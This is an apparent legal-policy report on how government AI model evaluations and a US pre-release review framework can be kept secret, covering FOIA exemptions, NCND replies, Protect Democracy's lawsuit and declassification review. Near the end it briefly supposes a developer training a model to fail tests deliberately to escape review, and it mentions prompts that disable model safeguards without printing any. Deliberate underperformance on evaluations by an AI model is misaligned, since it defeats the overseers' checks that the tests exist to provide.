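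On 3 November 2026, the High Court decided not to begin contempt proceedings against MI5 or any of its officers. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the judges thought proceedings would not be in the public interest, but that police could still pass evidence to prosecutors. In *Spies and judges*, a commentary on the decision, Green criticises the court for reasoning that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism. He points out that courts fine water companies even though the money could have been spent on preventing pollution. He concedes that the judges had a better reason when they declined simply to adopt another investigator's disputed findings. He doubts that prosecutors will act now that a court has found no public interest in proceedings.

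Losing judicial deference was more serious for MI5, which depends on judges accepting its assessments of danger without seeing everything behind them. In 2025 the High Court wrote that judges should defer only as far as they can have "confidence without reservation" in how the agencies prepare those assessments. It told agencies to provide evidence from the person with the most direct knowledge, or else name the people who supplied it. It also told any party that wants to use NCND to inform the court of earlier departures from the policy, in secret if necessary.

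The Investigatory Powers Tribunal called for "unannounced inspections" to test whether public bodies were telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025). It's too early to tell whether judges will refuse more of MI5's claims.

Clapper's false answer doesn't seem to have made U.S. courts much less deferential to intelligence agencies. Twelve years later, the D.C. Circuit still deferred to them in the case about surveillance of members of Congress. Clapper's answer was not an affidavit in that case, and judges usually look for bad faith in the case before them.

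The damage to public trust is hardest to measure. After Goldring's report, Beth said that institutions like MI5 "always protect their own", according to LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'*. Her opinion doesn't show how the wider public reacted.

The figures for the NSA are better. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 50% of Americans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data in July 2013 and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 40% approved and 53% disapproved. People already knew by the first survey that Clapper's answer was false, and leaks kept appearing between the two, so the change may have had little to do with him. Snowden later called Clapper's answer his breaking point, but he had already contacted journalists before the hearing.

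The evidence is therefore strongest for the loss of deference, because British judges described it themselves and gave agencies new instructions. Losing deference could also be the most damaging consequence for an AI agency, because the agency would usually have little to rely on in court except its own affidavit.

### Whether one exception should end a policy

Governments reply that a single departure shouldn't end an NCND policy. If one slip by a press officer ended it, every other agent would lose protection. Officials would also become more reluctant to disclose anything, even when they needed to warn people.

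American law largely accepts this argument. Henderson made the CIA acknowledge the dispatches that Hillenkoetter had quoted, but no others. If CAISI confirmed its test of Model M to warn hospitals about a danger, it could still refuse to discuss an unreleased model whose existence was secret.

In a 2014 British case about undercover police, which the High Court cited, a judge held that the police may sometimes keep using a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) response even after an officer has revealed his own role, if an answer could endanger others or expose police methods. In X's case, the attorney general gave up NCND only because of what he called exceptional circumstances, and he didn't concede that the wider policy had failed.

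Exceptions make NCND harder for intelligence agencies to defend in court, because they justify it partly by insisting that they never make any. In 2008 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted the foreign intelligence service's argument that the reply must be given "invariably" to be effective. The High Court noted that an authorised departure as extensive as the one to the BBC would be relevant to whether agencies could rely on NCND in later cases.

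How much exceptions weaken a policy of neither confirming nor denying results depends largely on how the agency chooses them. A rare public warning about a serious danger reveals little about the models the agency refuses to discuss, so it weakens the policy much less than regular reassurances would.

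## Can unclassified results and rules be withheld too?

An American agency can keep much of an AI evaluation secret without classifying it. FOIA lets it withhold a company's confidential business information (Exemption 4), information that another statute keeps secret (Exemption 3), and advice that officials exchange before a decision (Exemption 5). None of these exemptions is likely to cover a whole evaluation report.

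The government has already used all three in a lawsuit over the review framework, its unpublished arrangement for examining the most capable models before release. In October 2026 it withheld in full all 30 records it had found.

### Business secrets

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency "obtained from a person", which can mean a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in from food stamps. The lower courts applied a 1974 test and ordered the department to release the figures because doing so was unlikely to cause the shops substantial competitive harm.

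The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. AI developers can usually get such an assurance anyway, because Executive Order 14409, which created the review framework, calls for confidentiality.

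Suppose the developer of Model M gives the agency a description of its training data and the result of its own hospital test, 33 successes in 50 attempts. The agency can probably withhold both if the developer has kept them private. But the agency's own staff produced the score of 31 in 50, and the federal government doesn't count as a "person" here.

Courts let an agency withhold its own documents if releasing them would reveal what a company supplied. The agency could therefore argue that its score reveals a confidential fact about a model the developer supplied. That argument is reasonable before Model M goes on sale but much weaker afterward, when any customer can test how well the model hacks.

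### Other secrecy statutes

A statute counts under Exemption 3 only if it leaves the agency no choice about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or specifies the types of material it protects. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. The NSA has a very broad statute of its own, but CAISI would need to find another.

Unclassified results might be withheld under the law on cooperative research and development agreements, which federal laboratories use to do research with companies. The law forbids a laboratory to disclose confidential business information that its partner supplied. It also lets the laboratory's director protect results of the joint research from disclosure for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them.

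That five-year protection could cover the score even if Exemption 4 does not. If the agency tested Model M under such an agreement, it could argue that the score of 31 in 50 would have been confidential had it come from the developer. Whether CAISI can rely on this law depends on the kind of agreement it signed with each company. The agency would also face the same difficulty once the model was on sale.

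The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is narrower. It limits companies' legal liability to encourage them to warn the government about digital threats, and it requires agencies to withhold the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" they share under it. An indicator is information needed to identify or describe a threat, such as a security vulnerability.

If Model M's developer reported the prompt that disables the model's safeguards, the agency might be able to withhold the prompt as an indicator. It would struggle to withhold the hospital score on that basis, because knowing that a model succeeded 31 times in 50 doesn't help anyone identify a particular vulnerability, and because the agency measured the score itself rather than receiving it from a company.

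### Advice before a decision

Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that a private party in a lawsuit with the agency couldn't normally obtain. Its deliberative process privilege protects advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. Other privileges under the exemption protect lawyers' confidential advice, and communications with the president or his close advisers.

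The evaluators warned that releasing Model M unchanged would put hospitals at risk. That warning could count as advice if someone more senior had to decide what to tell the developer. But the score of 31 in 50 is a fact, and agencies usually have to release facts unless doing so would expose the advice.

An agency can also lose the privilege by adopting the advice. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 doesn't protect a document that an agency expressly adopts as the explanation for its final decision. If the agency's head objected to Model M's release "for the reasons in the evaluators' report", a requester would have a good claim to those reasons, though other exemptions might still protect them.

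### Harm and separable parts

Even when an exemption applies, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. Congress added this requirement by amendment in 2016.

The D.C. Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a case about FBI agents posing as journalists. The government had argued that disclosure would discourage officials from speaking candidly. The court found that explanation too general for most of the records because it didn't show how releasing those particular records would have that effect.

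An agency that withheld the advice on Model M would therefore have to explain why releasing it would make evaluators less candid about the next model. It might argue that evaluators would soften their warnings if companies could read them. That is plausible, but less convincing if the agency routinely sends its findings to the companies.

The foreseeable-harm rule makes less difference to the other exemptions. Agencies don't have to show harm when a statute prohibits disclosure, and officials must already identify potential damage when they classify information. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that an agency can withhold business information only if it foresees harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The ruling restores part of the harm inquiry that the Supreme Court had removed from the definition of "confidential".

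FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Suppose that, of the 24 pages on Model M, four describe the developer's training methods, three contain advice, and one contains the dangerous prompt. The agency must still release the other 16 if it can reasonably separate them. If it claims that it can't, it must describe what proportion of the report is exempt and how the exempt material is spread through it, under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Mead Data Central v. Air Force* (1977).

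Agencies routinely make such divisions. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the Justice Department withheld parts of eight pages of emails and of an eight-page chart, but all of a three-page memorandum.

### Protect Democracy asks for the rules

On 3 August 2026, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the government had finished the review framework on time, but declined to describe it. The official added that "things" being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and in context seemed to mean the framework. The White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation process need to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

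Four days later, the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the full text of the framework, the names of the companies involved or invited, and the legal authority for it. It also requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government had launched in July. It asked the agencies to release any separable parts of the records and provide a Vaughn index.

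Protect Democracy wants the rules, the names of those taking part, and the criteria for deciding who gets early access to a model. Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly leaves out the classified benchmarks and the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and the group didn't ask for test results. Even if it won completely, the public would learn how the government reviews models but not how any model had performed.

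ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. OSTP told the group to deliver its request another way, and the other two agencies didn't answer within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite the request. On 1 September the group sued all four agencies.

Protect Democracy also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over all non-exempt records, with an index of the rest, by 30 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that a later victory would be much less useful because developers release new models every few weeks or months. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, several models might have gone through a review whose rules the public could not examine.

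### From 132 pages to none

OSTP produced some records quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest redacted. He learned little more than that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

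On 15 September, the group narrowed its request in a joint report to the court. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what remained:

- the text of the review framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use a covered model before its release
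- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October with a letter and a Vaughn index. According to an account of both documents on the website Bot Mutiny, the agencies withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and claimed that they couldn't reasonably separate any part for release.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
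|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 communications to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. But an agreement to narrow a request and set dates for answering it doesn't ordinarily stop an agency from claiming exemptions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November.

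### Classifying a record after someone requests it

The government's use of Exemption 1 is surprising because the exemption covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Executive Order 14409 also suggests this, since it calls for a "classified benchmarking process" but a "voluntary framework". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) made the same distinction in its summary of the order. Both documents suggest that the framework wasn't originally meant to be secret, though neither prevents an official from classifying it.

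The official may have been wrong in August, or may have been speaking imprecisely about a document with a few classified passages. Somebody may also have classified the framework later.

Officials can classify information even after receiving a FOIA request for it. Section 1.7(d) of Executive Order 13526, President Obama's order on classification, allows this if the information meets all the ordinary conditions for classification and nobody has already released it to the public under proper authority. Officials must consider each document separately, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification must take part personally or direct the work. In *Goldberg v. Department of State* (1987), the D.C. Circuit upheld a classification made after a request.

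The rule prevents a junior official from classifying a whole batch of files as Secret because a request has arrived, but the head of an agency can still decide that a document needs more protection than staff had given it.

If someone classified the framework after 7 August, the government should therefore be able to identify a senior official who took part in or directed the decision. The same applies to any of the 28 communications with AI companies that the government classified after the request. If the framework was classified before 7 August, its markings should normally show its classification level and who classified it. Either the official's identity or the markings would let the judge check whether the government followed the procedure.

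According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, the White House also met selected companies on 4 August to review the framework. A private meeting probably doesn't count as a release to the public, so it wouldn't rule out classifying the framework later. But if the framework was already classified by then, everyone who read it needed authorisation. If it wasn't yet classified, the government would have to explain how it could protect a document that uncleared outsiders had already read.

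The 28 communications raise a similar problem because officials sent them to AI companies. Some companies have cleared staff and secure systems, but if officials used ordinary email, they presumably didn't think the messages were classified at the time.

ONCD's description of the danger is also odd. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. None of the three classification levels uses that phrase, which falls between the "serious" damage required for Secret information and the "exceptionally grave" damage required for Top Secret.

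"Grave damage" sounds closest to Top Secret, which would be hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. More likely, whoever wrote the letter was careless. Exemption 1 applies at every classification level, so the imprecise wording wouldn't defeat the claim. But judges defer only to reasonably specific explanations, so the government would be wise to name the level in an affidavit.

Protect Democracy told the court that it didn't want classified information, because it believed the framework was unclassified. If the government proves that it properly classified the whole framework, the group will have little left to argue about that document.

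### Can a finished policy count as deliberation?

The government also claimed Exemption 5 for the framework. According to Bot Mutiny, the government cited the deliberative process, attorney-client and presidential communications privileges.

The deliberative process privilege seems the weakest of these grounds for withholding the framework. Officials announced that they had finished the document, and its title doesn't call it a draft. In *Sears*, the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from the policy that results, because it worried about "secret law" and the public has a strong interest in knowing the rules its government applies.

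The government couldn't show that the framework is deliberative just by arguing that it is voluntary and therefore isn't law. If officials have settled on the document and use it to decide how they will review models, it is no longer advice about what the policy should be.

In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), environmental campaigners sought draft opinions on whether a proposed rule for power plants would endanger protected species. The Supreme Court let the agencies withhold the drafts, even though they turned out to be the agencies' last opinions on that version of the rule. The test was whether the agency had treated a document as its settled position. That test helps Protect Democracy's case for releasing the framework, unless officials can show that they still regarded the 31 July text as a proposal.

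Sharing the text with AI companies creates another problem for withholding it under Exemption 5, which covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Court held that the exemption didn't cover documents that Native American tribes had exchanged with the government while seeking a share of scarce water, because the tribes were representing their own interests, which competed with those of other applicants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google likewise had their own interests when they commented on a draft of the framework.

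*Klamath* most directly affects the companies' comments and officials' letters to them. An internal document doesn't automatically lose protection under *Klamath* when someone later gives an outsider a copy. But deliberately sharing it with companies that have a stake in the outcome would make it harder for officials to argue that their deliberations required keeping it private.

The government would probably have a stronger claim under the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as advice. Courts have treated it as harder to overcome than other privileges, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In another lawsuit over a legal memo about military strikes on boats, a judge rejected the attorney-client and deliberative process claims but was still considering the presidential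 privilege claim.

That privilege has limits. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a trial judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed. The government had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers, and the judge criticised what she called governance by "secret law". Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but Protect Democracy could argue that its case is stronger, because officials showed the framework to people outside the government.

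Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better. The draft is dated nine days before Trump signed the final version. ONCD said it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. A judge would probably accept that at least the legal discussion was privileged.

But the government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. If the agencies found no later document, they may have launched the programmes without writing a final explanation of why they were lawful, or they may have kept one in files they didn't search. Protect Democracy can challenge the search separately from the exemptions.

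### A cybersecurity law for a policy document

For Exemption 3, the government relied on CISA 2015, the law on sharing information about cyber threats. It is hard to see how that law covers the whole framework. According to press reports cited in Protect Democracy's memorandum, the framework defines which closed models count as covered, provides for a 30-day review in a high-security environment, and requires logs of access to the model. These are rules for the government and developers, and they don't sound like cyber threat indicators that a company shared.

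If the framework contains an example of a vulnerability that a developer reported, the government could withhold the example, but it would still have to release the surrounding text unless another exemption covered it. Part of that text may repeat the public executive order, which mentions the 30 days of access and the trusted partners. It's hard to see what harm the government could foresee from releasing those passages.

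CISA 2015 was also due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. This probably doesn't matter to the case, because the law continues to protect information that companies shared under it before it expires, and the most recent record on the index is dated 17 September.

### The names of the trusted partners

The government has a better argument for withholding the names of organisations that received early access. It told Protect Democracy that it had drawn these "trusted partners" from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. A company's customer list is commercial information, and many companies keep theirs private. Under *Argus Leader*, the government no longer has to show substantial competitive harm to establish that such a list is confidential.

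Exemption 4 doesn't let a judge weigh the public interest in disclosure against the company's privacy. Protect Democracy fears that officials could favour companies with political connections. That may be a good reason for the public to want the names, but a court can't order their release under this exemption for that reason alone.

The claim is still open to challenge because officials decided which customers to clear, rather than receiving that decision in a submission. If one company proposed 40 customers and the government cleared 25, the choice of those 25 is the government's own information. But releasing their names would reveal 25 entries on the company's list, so a court might protect the names anyway.

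A 2023 D.C. Circuit decision could help Protect Democracy. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, had asked who supplied the federal government with a drug for executions. The court held that information about the suppliers wasn't "commercial" merely because publicity might have commercial consequences for them. The AI companies' customer lists are more obviously commercial, but the government would still need to explain why each name qualified for withholding. If a partner had publicly announced its early access, the developer could hardly claim to have kept that name confidential.

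Protecting the names wouldn't justify withholding all 46 pages either. Suppose an official sent several companies a message listing the organisations that could use a covered model and the conditions for using it. The government could black out the names and release the conditions. To withhold the entire message, it would have to show that the rest was also exempt or couldn't be separated from the names.

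### What the index gave away

The October reply refused to release records, but it was not an NCND reply because it confirmed that the framework exists. It also gave the framework's title and date and showed that it is only seven pages long. Protect Democracy can now challenge each exemption claimed for each record. The FBI gave the New Civil Liberties Alliance an NCND reply without searching, so that group got no list of records.

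Readers can also draw some conclusions from the index alone. ONCD described the 28 communications as identifying partners cleared for access to "a covered model", so by 17 September officials were treating at least one model as covered. They may have started much earlier, since the first communication is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework.

OpenAI's agreement to limit new models to trusted partners became public on 26 June, and around the same time the government was letting selected organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5. The earliest communications may well concern one of those models, although according to Bot Mutiny's description, the index names neither company. If so, officials were choosing who could use new models before they had finished writing the rules.

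The index also lists no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, even though Protect Democracy had kept that item in its narrowed request. An omission like this usually means the agencies found no matching record. If they wanted to conceal whether such terms existed, they would have to issue an NCND reply and defend it.

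## How can a secret result be reviewed and declassified?

Someone refused an AI test result can challenge the refusal through a FOIA lawsuit or mandatory declassification review. A lawsuit puts the dispute before a judge, who usually defers to the agency in national security cases. Mandatory declassification review can put it before a panel of senior officials, who tend to release more than judges do but may take a decade to reach a case. Either way, the requester is unlikely to see a model's results while the model is still among the best.

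### From a FOIA request to a judge

An agency has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request, and can take longer in unusual circumstances, such as when it needs to consult another agency. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), whose head reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, proposed its first FOIA rules in March (Federal Register, 2026). Under these rules, if a record such as an AI evaluation result might contain a company's confidential business information, ONCD would normally let the company object before releasing it. If another agency wrote the record, ONCD would typically refer the request to that agency, and the requester couldn't appeal the referral.

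A requester can ask an agency to expedite a request, and the agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to grant this. Under ONCD's proposed rules, the requester must show either that delay could threaten someone's life or safety, or that their main work is informing the public and the matter is urgent. A news site asking about a model launched that week would have a good case, but a university researcher might not. An expedited request moves up the queue, but the same exemptions apply.

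If the agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which then has another 20 working days to decide. After that the requester can sue. If the agency doesn't answer the original request by the deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first.

The judge decides the matter afresh and may also read the disputed records in private, though judges often decline to. In *Novak v. CIA*, decided in February 2026, a woman sought records about her mother's officially acknowledged service at the CIA. *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the judge thought the CIA had plausibly explained why the records were still sensitive, although two were more than 50 years old, and refused to inspect them.

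A judge's private inspection of records is less useful against an NCND reply, because the agency may not have searched for any. The judge can read a secret affidavit instead. If the judge finds that a score is properly classified, the requester loses under Exemption 1, however useful the score would be to the public.

### Asking for declassification instead

Section 3.5 of President Obama's classification order provides for mandatory declassification review, in which a requester asks an agency to check whether a record still meets the conditions for classification. If it doesn't, the agency must declassify it but can still withhold it on other legal grounds. For example, the NSA could declassify Model M's score of 31 in 50 and then withhold it under the agency's own secrecy statute.

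Almost anyone can ask for a secret result to be reviewed for declassification. The main exception is that intelligence agencies, including the NSA, need only accept requests from American citizens and permanent residents. A campaign group would therefore have to get an eligible member of its staff to apply to the NSA.

The requester must describe the record specifically enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. "The 24-page report on Model M dated 14 March" would probably be specific enough. Agencies can reject requests for whole series of files or for broad subjects, such as "everything about dangerous AI".

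Three other limits could block a request:

- The agency need not review information again if it has done so in the past two years, though it must tell the requester what it decided and how to appeal.
- The information can't be the subject of a pending lawsuit.
- The record can't be in certain intelligence files that Congress has exempted from FOIA searches.

The two-year rule suits old diplomatic cables better than AI results. If someone requests Model M's score just after its launch and the agency keeps it secret, the agency can give the next requester the same decision 18 months later, when the model may be obsolete.

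Through its lawsuit over the review framework, Protect Democracy obtained the framework's title, date and length, which is all anyone would need to describe it. But the rule on lawsuits makes this AI record ineligible for declassification review while the case continues.

### The panel and its backlog

A requester who loses an appeal within the agency can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. According to ISOO, the panel's decisions bind the whole government and only the president can overturn them. A requester can't appeal the panel's decision to a court.

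A requester can also appeal to the panel, known as ISCAP, if the agency takes more than a year to answer the original request or more than 180 days to answer an internal appeal. The requester then has 60 days to do so. In December 2023, the panel rejected an appeal from a user of the records website MuckRock because it arrived after the 60 days had passed, even though the agency had already missed its own 180-day limit (ISCAP, 2023).

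When the panel does decide a case, it often declassifies at least part of the record. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that the panel ruled on 33 documents in fiscal year 2024, declassifying 20 in full and 6 in part. The panel's members can decide for themselves whether a record should stay classified, whereas a judge asks only whether the agency's fear is plausible.

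But those 33 documents came from only 14 appeals. The panel closed another 44 because they were ineligible or the requester had withdrawn, and it received 34 new ones, so the backlog shrank by 24. With about 1,200 pending, clearing the rest at that rate would take 50 years.

The backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while the number decided each year fell from 49 to 24 (ISCAP, 2019). LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that appeals routinely take more than a decade, which keeps most journalists from using the process.

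The panel is still active. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* lists decisions from January to August 2026 and a release of records about the September 11 attacks for the 25th anniversary. On 31 August, the panel released 38 documents from the files of a former FBI official. The case number, 2008-026, suggests that the requester waited about 18 years.

In August 2026 the panel's docket still held more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. New procedures from ISOO (2026) let the panel send such cases back, but the agency gets another year for an initial decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal, plus 30 days in either case. This might reduce the panel's work without getting the requester a quicker answer.

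The new procedures also require agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's decisions, which could help more with AI. If the panel declassified one model's score on a hacking test, the agency would have to consider that decision when classifying other models' scores, so one successful appeal could help many later requesters.

### Why declassification review may fail for AI results

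Section 3.6(a) of the order allows an agency to give an NCND reply to a request for declassification review as well as to a FOIA request. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes an extreme case. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asked the CIA to review Iraq's declaration on its weapons programmes, which the UN Security Council received in December 2002. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had the 12,000-page document, even though the document's existence was public knowledge and FAS had a copy of its table of contents.

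The panel can review an NCND reply, but in 2026 it upheld two from the CIA. The case numbers suggest that the requesters appealed in 2013 and 2019. Someone who appealed an NCND reply about Model M might therefore wait years and then have the panel uphold the agency's refusal to say whether a report exists.

Even without an NCND reply, a requester can't describe a record that nobody outside the government has heard of. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations, for instance, doesn't help a requester ask for a particular report. A FOIA request is a better way to find out what exists, because the agency has to search for records unless it gives an NCND reply. If the requester sues and obtains a Vaughn index, the index may supply the details needed for a declassification request after the lawsuit ends.

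The order also exempts information from review if it originated with the current president or vice president, their staffs, committees that the president appointed, or parts of the Executive Office of the President that "solely advise and assist" the president.

ONCD is part of the Executive Office, but it probably falls outside the exclusion. Congress created it by statute and gave it work beyond advising the president, such as coordinating how agencies carry out cyber policy. Courts use nearly the same wording to decide which White House offices are subject to FOIA. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the Office of Science and Technology was subject to FOIA because it evaluated federal science programmes as well as advising the president.

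ONCD accepts that FOIA applies to it, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it solely advises and assists the president. It could argue that the executive order's exclusion is broader than FOIA's, but no known ruling supports that argument. ONCD's proposed rules cover FOIA and Privacy Act requests but contain no procedure for declassification review.

The exclusion depends on where the information originated, not who holds it. An NSA evaluation is still eligible for review if ONCD has a copy. The review framework could be excluded if the president's own staff wrote it, and the government's claim of presidential communications privilege suggests that the president's close advisers were at least involved. The exclusion covers only the current president's administration, though another law can delay access to presidential records for years afterwards.

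The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) doesn't appear to have given many "neither confirm nor deny" replies, if any. In its *2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report* (2025), it answered "Not applicable" when asked how many it had given, which could mean that it gave none or that it doesn't count them. The report covers the year before the government created the review framework.

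### Challenges from inside the government

People allowed to read a classified result can challenge its classification without having to guess that it exists. These people can include government evaluators and cleared staff at an AI company. CustomsMobile's *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*, a copy of the panel's rules, indicates that they can go to the panel if the agency doesn't answer the challenge within 120 days or an internal appeal within 90. Those limits are much shorter than the ones for the public.

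Such appeals are rare. The panel decided only one in the 2024 fiscal year, from someone with access to classified information at the NSA. It upheld the classification but gave the NSA detailed instructions about marking which portions were classified. Under similar instructions, an agency could mark a dangerous prompt in an AI report as classified and a harmless score as unclassified, but it would still have to decide whether to publish the score.

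An agency can also release information that properly qualifies as classified. Section 3.1(d) of the order allows this in exceptional cases, when the agency's head or senior official for classification decides that the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. If criminals started using Model M against hospitals, either official could declassify the evaluators' warning without releasing the prompt that disables the model's safeguards. But the official can refuse, and nobody can use the provision to force a release in court.

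### When secrecy runs out

A classification expires on the date, or after the event, that the official set, usually within ten years. This happens even if no requester has won an appeal.

Records with permanent historical value are declassified automatically on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A report of this kind classified in January 2027 would be declassified on 31 December 2052. The rule doesn't cover records that the government considers temporary, which an agency may have destroyed by then. It also doesn't cover nuclear secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act, which stay secret.

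Agencies can keep some information classified for longer, but only in categories the order lists. These include information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction, and information that would reveal current vulnerabilities in systems related to national security. After 50 years, the categories narrow mainly to human intelligence sources and key concepts in the design of weapons of mass destruction. In August, ISOO (2026) issued a list showing that the CIA has approval to exempt some information at 25, 50 and 75 years.

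### A result classified on launch day

Suppose an official classifies Model M's score on the day the model launches, and ONCD has a copy. On the same day, one person sends ONCD a FOIA request for the score and another asks for declassification review. Nobody sues.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026), which covers the third fiscal quarter (April to June), shows a backlog of 144 requests. ONCD processed 110 requests that quarter and received 13. At that pace, it would clear the backlog in 144 ÷ 110 = 1.3 quarters, or about four months. This may be optimistic because the report predates the review framework, and a classified AI result could take much longer than an ordinary request. At half the pace, ONCD would need about eight months.

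AI companies can release a better model in that time. In late June, OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6, and by the end of September AISI had published results for GPT-6 Astra. Models that anyone can download follow about six to eight months later, judging by CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 days | ONCD must decide whether to expedite the FOIA request, if asked |
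| 4 weeks | ONCD's answer to the FOIA request is due |
| 3 months | The developer may have a better model |
| 4 months | ONCD reaches the FOIA request, at its spring 2026 pace |
| 6 to 8 months | Anyone may be able to download a comparable model |
| 1 year | The other requester can go to the panel if ONCD hasn't answered |
| Just over 2 years, at the earliest | ONCD's new deadline expires, if the panel sends the case back |
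| 10 years | The classification expires, if the official chose the usual limit |
| More than 10 years | The panel decides the appeal, at its recent pace |
| 25 years | Automatic declassification, if the report has permanent historical value |

The usual ten-year limit could therefore expire before the panel decided whether the score should be secret.

Agencies can take years even when a case never reaches the panel. The Black Vault (2026), a website that collects declassified records, asked the CIA in May 2021 to review an old interrogation manual. The CIA first answered in February 2024 and decided an internal appeal in July 2026. The website received the most complete official version yet, but a five-year delay matters more for an AI result than for a historic manual.

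Suing can produce an answer sooner. Protect Democracy got a Vaughn index 12 weeks after its request for the review framework, although the government withheld every record listed. A full lawsuit can take years. In 2013 the ACLU won its appeal over the CIA's drone records, but in 2016 the courts were still deciding whether the CIA could withhold their contents.

### What an old result is worth, and what stays dangerous

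A two-year-old score for an AI model would be of little use to a hospital that could buy a much better model. The score would matter more if the hospital still used the old model, or if criminals had a copy of that model. Old results can also show how quickly the danger is growing, as AISI's 2025 estimate for open-weight models did.

The evaluators' warning could stay useful longer than the score. Suppose somebody uses Model M to shut down a hospital three years after the model's launch. The report would show whether officials knew about that danger and what they advised the developer to do. It would also help researchers judge whether tests on a simulated hospital network predict what happens in a real one.

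Scores are usually the safest part of an evaluation to release later, because they don't explain how to do anything. The test itself can stay sensitive for as long as the government keeps using it. If a developer obtained the questions, it could train a model to do well on them without making the model better at anything else, or to fail them deliberately and escape review.

A prompt that disables safeguards may work on newer models even after the developer has fixed the flaw behind it. A flaw in a downloadable model is harder to fix because the developer can't change the copies people already have. But anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards without the prompt, so keeping it secret may not protect much. If Model M found a flaw in the software that hospitals use, the details would stay dangerous until hospitals had installed the fix, which could be long after the software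 company released it.

Biological and nuclear results can stay dangerous for decades, even after newer AI models come out. Instructions for growing a virus that are accurate in 2027 could still work in 2052, so an agency could have good reason to keep them secret for 25 years or more.

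## What do British and European law allow?

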